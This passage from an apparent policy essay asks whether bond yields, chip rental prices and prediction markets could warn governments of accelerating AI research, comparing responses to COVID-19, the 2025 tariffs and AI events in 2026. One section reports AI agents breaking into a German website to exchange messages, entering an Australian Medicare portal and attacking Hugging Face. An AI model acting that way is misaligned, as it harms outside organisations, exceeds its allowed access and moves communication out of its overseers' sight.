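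They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI had moved earlier on 17 of the dates and later on 13. Almost all of the clear fall in yields came around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. This is the best reason to think the bonds were responding to AI, because an unrelated event would be unlikely to coincide mainly with those releases.

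With so few dates, it is still hard to rule out other news as the cause. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when investors had an obvious reason to buy safe government bonds. The result remains statistically significant if any single date is removed, but not if certain pairs or trios are. More than half of the releases were in 2025, many within weeks of one another, so their windows overlap heavily. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of these developers.

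The fall in yields is puzzling because, under the simple formula, yields should rise when people learn that AI is progressing faster. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average fall would mean investors had lowered their forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 points. Across 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Those are very large changes after what looked like good news about AI, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations.

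One explanation for falling yields is that AI gains go to wealthy people, who save a large share of them and push interest rates down. Another comes from the finance economists Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron, who argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes American government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while much public spending does not. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If they are right, falling yields are a sign of optimism. However, if investors had come to see the debt as safer, one would expect the cost of insuring it against default to fall, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in that cost.

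The economist Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), separated models that anyone can download from those their developers keep private. According to Andrews and Farboodi, he found that yields fell around releases of private models but rose around releases of downloadable ones. This could mean that investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is. It is also another reason to be cautious about using yields to gauge AI progress.

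Even if economists agreed on the cause, the effect would be too small to use in an emergency. Suppose a bond yield moves by 0.06 percentage points on a typical day, for reasons unrelated to AI. Over 60 trading days, it would typically drift by nearly half a percentage point, several times the size of the average reaction to a model release. Economists can find such a reaction by averaging many releases over several years, but an official could not distinguish the reaction to a single release from the bond market's ordinary movement.

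### Chip rental prices

The hourly rental price of AI chips is more directly tied to AI research than share prices or interest rates are. If AI systems began to do valuable research on their own, their developers would want to run many more of them and would need more chips to do so. Suppose that one chip can run an AI agent that does $20 worth of work an hour. Developers would be willing to pay up to $20 an hour to rent that chip, and competition could raise the rental price from $2 to several times that within weeks, because new chips and data centres take much longer to build.

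A sudden rise in prices across several kinds of chip would be worth investigating, though it might have an ordinary cause, such as a popular new product or a delayed factory. It would not show whether the chips were doing research or answering customers' questions. If prices did not rise, that would be only weak reassurance, because large developers own many of their chips or rent them on long contracts. A company could move thousands of chips from customer service to research overnight without renting any more. Better software could also let it do more research with the same chips.

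### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people trade a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens. If the contract trades at 30 cents, traders as a group think the event has roughly a 30% chance. A contract can be directly about AI, such as one that pays if METR reports an acceleration factor above three by the end of the year, so its price takes much less guesswork to interpret than a bond yield. Employees who knew about unpublished results might trade on them and move the price before any announcement, although this could break their employment contracts or the law.

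These markets work badly for distant or catastrophic events. Even if an event is certain, a contract that pays $1 in ten years is worth only about 68 cents today at an interest rate of 4%, unless the exchange pays interest on the money. The price of a contract on human extinction would stay near zero however high the risk, because no buyer would be alive to collect.

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus avoid these problems by asking for opinions without money at stake, but their questions can also stop being informative. The forecast probability that AI would match human intelligence before 2040 had risen above 95% by late 2023, according to Andrews and Farboodi, so later progress could hardly raise it further. A question about how long superintelligence would take to follow an early form of general AI is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, but it had only 344 participants in June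 2026, compared with more than 1,900 for the main question about when general AI will arrive. With fewer participants, a government would have less reason to expect that forecast to change promptly when new evidence appeared.

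## Government responses with and without market signals

Comparing bank rescues with AI policy cannot show whether governments act faster when they can watch a market price, because the two also differ in law, politics and deadlines. A few episodes hold more of these factors constant. In 2020, two parts of the US government responded to the same virus while relying on different numbers. In April 2025, the US president kept a policy while share prices fell, then changed it after bond prices fell too. During 2026, officials dealt with AI incidents and discoveries that had no market price.

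### One virus and two sets of numbers

American health officials confirmed the country's first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020. They followed the disease mainly through positive tests, which come well after infection because symptoms take about five days to appear and the patient then has to get a test and wait for the result. If infections double every three days and results arrive ten days after infection, even a perfect count shows only about a tenth of current infections.

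The American COVID-19 count had serious flaws. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent state laboratories faulty test kits in early February, and at first it mostly limited testing to people who had been to China or had met a known patient. On 29 February, officials announced what they believed was the first American death. In April, California officials found that the disease had killed a woman in the state on 6 February.

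The Federal Reserve was mainly worried about the economy and the financial system, where it could follow prices from minute to minute.

| Date in 2020 | Public health | Markets and the Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | First confirmed US case | |
| 31 January | Public health emergency and limits on travel from China | |
| 19 February | | US shares reach a record high |
| 28 February | | Shares are 13% below the record; the Fed's chair promises to act as appropriate |
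| 3 March | | Emergency interest rate cut of half a point |
| 12 March | | Offer of up to $1.5 trillion in short-term loans as bond trading falters |
| 13 March | National emergency | |
| 15 March | | Interest rates cut to near zero and at least $700 billion of bond purchases |
| 16 March | National guidelines against gatherings of more than ten people | |
| 23 March | | Unlimited bond purchases and new lending to companies |

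In the US response to Covid-19, the Federal Reserve had live market prices to draw on but was no faster than health officials, judging by the dates of their main actions. Health officials took their first major action 11 days after the first confirmed US case, and the Federal Reserve took its first after 43 days. The strongest national health measures and the cut in interest rates to near zero came one day apart.

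The Federal Reserve looks much faster if each authority's response is timed from the start of its own problem. Trading in government bonds became seriously disorderly in the second week of March 2020, and the Federal Reserve responded within days. The virus had been spreading in the United States for weeks before the guidelines of 16 March. Timing the responses this way seems fairer, since the Federal Reserve had little reason to lend before markets were in trouble. But the result then depends on the start date, which is much easier to identify when there is a price.

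The Federal Reserve had advantages besides prices. It could cut interest rates by a vote of its own committee, and it copied several of the lending programmes it opened that month from ones used in 2008. The federal government, by contrast, had no general power to close businesses or keep people at home, which American law leaves largely to the states. A rate cut also requires much less of the public than a stay-at-home order.

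The fall in share prices was an early signal about the pandemic as well as the economy. By 28 February, when the United States had fewer than 100 confirmed cases, American shares had lost an eighth of their value. The Federal Reserve responded by preparing to support markets, but the White House, which could see the same fall, did not respond with stronger health measures. The fall instead gave President Trump a reason to play down the danger. On 24 February, as shares dropped, he wrote that the virus was "very much under control" and that the stock market was starting to look very good to him.

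### Tariffs and bond yields in April 2025

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced a 10% tariff on nearly all imports, with higher rates for dozens of countries from 9 April. American shares fell by about 12% over the next four trading days, and he kept the tariffs.

Government bond yields fell at first, as they usually do when frightened investors buy bonds for safety. The ten-year yield then rose from about 4.0% on Friday 4 April to about 4.5% early on Wednesday 9 April, which suggested that investors were selling bonds instead. The higher tariffs took effect just after midnight that Wednesday. About 13 hours later, Trump paused most of them for 90 days, though he kept the 10% rate and raised the tariffs on China.

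Officials gave different reasons for the tariff pause. Trump told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people had been getting "a little queasy". Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, said the bond market had added some urgency to the decision. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the pause had been Trump's strategy all along. Hassett's account is more credible, because he gained little by admitting that investors had forced a retreat, while Bessent had an obvious reason to deny it. Business leaders and members of Congress had also been pressing for a pause, so the bond market may have determined only its timing.

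This is probably the best evidence that a market signal can make a government act sooner, because two of the people involved said it had some effect. For the bank rescues, that can only be inferred from the order of events. It also suggests that bond yields influenced Trump when share prices had not, perhaps because the government has to pay those yields. An extra half percentage point costs it $5 billion a year on every $1 trillion it borrows.

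Trump responded by lifting a restriction his own government had imposed. If officials ordered a pause in AI training and AI shares collapsed, similar pressure would push them to end the pause, however good the reasons for it.

A recent case at Nvidia suggests the same thing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a national security scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. In *AI #196*, the commentator thezvi attributes Trump's intervention to a steep fall in the market. That would be a very fast response to a price, but it is only one person's explanation. Trump may have wanted an ally back in the job regardless of the market, since Huang had sided with him against slowing AI development (The Indian Express).

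### How slowly news of AI incidents travelled

Several AI systems broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. These security incidents show how long it can take a government to learn of a problem inside an AI company when no price reveals it, though they do not measure how fast AI research is moving.

In May, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it to exchange messages. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials learned of this some weeks before the press revealed it on 4 September. On 18 June, another OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face.

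| Target | Intrusion | OpenAI learned of its role | Others learned | Delay before others learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German website | May | Some weeks before 4 September | 4 September, from the press | 14 to 18 weeks |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, from OpenAI | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |

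Hugging Face detected the attack itself and had its own reasons to disclose it, so the public heard of it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The other two disclosures depended on OpenAI noticing what its agents had done and on someone then reporting it.

In the Medicare case, between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew anything. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the second delay. Shortening the first would have required better monitoring of the agents.

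An acceleration in AI research is harder to notice than any of these intrusions, because no victim discovers that its computers have been breached.

The US government responded slowly even after the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Irwin, the Senate was on summer break until 14 September. On the day it returned, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described lawmakers as having no shared view of what to do. Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the next recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

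The White House acted first, on 29 September, with an executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies, 71 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It had started work by 16 October with a 120-day deadline, and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

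The incidents presumably contributed to all this, but AI executives' public appeals for a slowdown in September may have too. Either way, a visible attack with an identified culprit led to a voluntary agreement ten weeks later. Poor information is unlikely to explain most of that delay.

### Fast action without prices

Governments can act fast without a market signal. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, American aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft in the country's airspace to land. They had the authority to give the order, the danger was visible on television, and landing the planes was an obvious first step.

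In an opinion article, Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA recalls warnings that failed to prevent the September 11 attacks, including a memo about suspicious students at flight schools in Arizona and a stream of classified reports of an imminent plot. She argues that officials often have the pieces of a warning but nobody puts them together in a way that prompts action. Her other examples include the *Challenger* space shuttle and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Because all of her examples ended in disaster, they cannot show how often similar warnings were false alarms. She acknowledges that not every warning deserves drastic action.

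In a more recent case, involving AI, the US government acted without a disaster to focus attention. In late November 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption, though nobody could yet use it in practice. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that the company shared its research with the government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

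Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* dates the warning to only days after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies endorsed the advice the same evening. Officials may have known privately for much longer, so the true response time is uncertain. Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that the internet infrastructure company had been briefed but could not yet give all the details.

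Officials learned about the weakness in encryption from companies rather than from a market price, and they would have to learn about faster AI research the same way. But they already had a remedy for the encryption weakness, since the government had published standards for the new encryption and set a goal of switching by the start of 2031. The NSA also had authority over the most sensitive networks. And because the warning didn't restrict AI companies, they had every reason to support it.

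The response was also mild. The agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, and they brought forward a change already under way. The case shows that a confidential disclosure can lead to quick official advice, but such advice is much easier to give than an order to stop training a model.

### Four weeks after METR's assessment

On 5 November 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. The following weeks are the closest so far to a test of how governments respond to news of an acceleration rather than an incident.

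The assessment alarmed Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project. He said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* quotes him and reports demands that at least the US Congress see the full version. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a joint committee of the House and Senate to deal with automated AI research.

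The clearest federal step came on 3 December, 28 days after METR published. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that members of the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each aimed to have an independent board committee meet by then.

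The meeting was mainly about carrying out the accord of 29 September, which came before METR's assessment, so the meeting probably would have happened without the assessment. The milestones in CNA's report concern whether companies can control their models. For example, companies are to announce by the end of December how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the milestones limits the speed of AI research or requires companies to measure it. An auditor inside each company might eventually notice an acceleration, but only as a side effect.

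Congress was in a poor position to respond. The Democrats had won control of both chambers two days before METR published, but the new members do not take their seats until 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the incoming majority's many promises to investigate technology companies, and the majority will have subpoena power once it is seated. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. In the winter of 1933, too, an alarming number appeared after an election but before the winners took office, although this time the president is not changing.

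One month in one country is a weak test. METR found that the pace of research had doubled over the course of a year, and Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. Nobody in government had promised to act on such a doubling. A sensible official might have read the assessment, become somewhat more worried and waited for the next one. The quiet month is therefore better evidence of how officials treat a moderate, disputed signal than of how they would treat an acceleration factor of ten.

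### Chatham House on what lets a crisis produce action

Chatham House argues from its study of past crises that whether a crisis leads to effective governance depends on how people frame the event, whether someone has concentrated and legitimate authority, whether institutions already have ways to turn decisions into action, and whether the important players' incentives align.

How officials frame a crisis affects what they feel entitled to do. British policymakers treated COVID-19 as a security threat, which gave them access to resources they could not otherwise have used. Concentrated authority lets officials bypass people who could normally veto a decision, but only if others accept that authority. Existing procedures matter because governments in a crisis usually speed up the procedures they have and seldom create new ones. Aligned incentives matter most later, when companies and rival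 politicians try to undo the emergency measures.

Bank rescues tend to have all four, at least at first. Everyone calls a failing bank a crisis, central banks have recognised authority over it, they have lent to banks many times before, and few people gain from a general panic. METR's assessment had almost none of them. It described a trend inside one company, with no visible damage, and gave no official a duty to respond. The Super Intelligence Force might in time provide authority and procedures, but it was a month old and Trump had set it up largely to keep America ahead.

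The account also explains why the encryption warning went smoothly, since the agencies had respected expertise and a plan they had already published. However, it fits past cases partly because it is flexible. Chatham House offers no way to measure legitimacy or alignment before a crisis, so after a slow response one can almost always find a missing condition.

Officials still need clear information, because they cannot frame an event they do not know about. Chatham House suggests a stopgap for governments that cannot see inside AI companies, in which outsiders monitor how AI systems behave through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch trading before they inspect a firm. This might reveal a dangerous product, but it would miss an acceleration driven by systems that a company used only internally.

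Chatham House recommends crisis powers that would let governments demand data quickly and restrict operations temporarily, subject to court review, but these powers would help only if a government wanted to use them.

### Missing signals or something else

Better signals would speed up an AI emergency response only if poor signals are what holds it back. Officials may also lack legal powers, fear falling behind other countries, or not want to slow AI development.

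There is a good case for blaming missing signals. Anthropic's co-founder McCandlish wrote, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, that policymakers find it hard to judge the rate of progress. But officials had some information. On 30 September, five weeks before METR's assessment, Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to automate the whole research process. He puts the chance that this happens by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

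Weak evidence may excuse officials for not ordering a pause, but it is a poor reason not to ask Anthropic to share METR's full report confidentially. The 3 December milestones included no such request, though officials may have made one privately.

The lack of legal powers is a more serious obstacle to strong action. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* sets out how many votes an AI law would need. Ending a filibuster, the tactic that lets a minority block most bills, takes 60 senators. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. If every Democrat in the new Congress voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to survive a veto. 80,000 Hours thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach but an override is not at the present level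 of concern.

Officials could still do a good deal without a new law. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Courts had not fully tested how far the act reaches, and requiring reports is a much smaller step than stopping research. But the government had claimed a power to collect information about AI and then gave it up, so a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain why it knows so little. The former CISA director argues that the government could hold weekly meetings on AI warning signs, with a senior White House official responsible for acting on them, without a new statute or agency.

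Competition between states could explain why even officials who accept the danger of AI are reluctant to restrict it. A government that rescues its banks does not usually weaken itself against a rival, but one that pauses AI research alone might. Trump told the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* Competition is a good explanation for reluctance to pause research, but a poor one for reluctance to have companies report privately to the government, which would do little to reduce American companies' lead. Fear of China might even be a reason to collect the information, since officials would want to know how fast their own companies were moving.

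That leaves unwillingness, for which there is direct evidence. Trump rejected the call to slow AI in September, and iDNES.cz reports that he does not share experts' fears and that he says nobody can put the brakes on AI development. A better chart would probably not persuade a president with this view to order a pause. His administration has accepted auditors, internal controls and incident reports, so it seems to oppose slowing AI and binding rules more than oversight in general.

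Unwillingness and missing signals overlap as explanations. In April 2025 Trump was unwilling to suspend his tariffs until the bond market made keeping them more painful. Everyone already knew that the tariffs were in force and that investors disliked them, so the rise in yields mattered at least as much for the pressure it created as for the information it provided. METR's assessment gave officials information but put very little pressure on them, because an acceleration does the government no harm on the day officials learn of it. If investors welcome faster research, market pressure may even favour letting the acceleration continue.

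Voters are another source of pressure. 80,000 Hours reports that four in five Americans, including nearly 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But elections are slower than markets, and November's result gave no one new powers until January.

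The new Congress will provide a better test of these explanations. Its leaders will want to investigate and will have the power to demand documents, but they probably won't have the votes to overrule the president. If members obtain the unredacted assessment, find it alarming and still cannot get the government to act, it will be hard to blame poor information. If they learn from it that Anthropic's research is moving much faster than the public version implies, and enough Republicans then join them, the missing signal will have mattered more than the events of November suggest.
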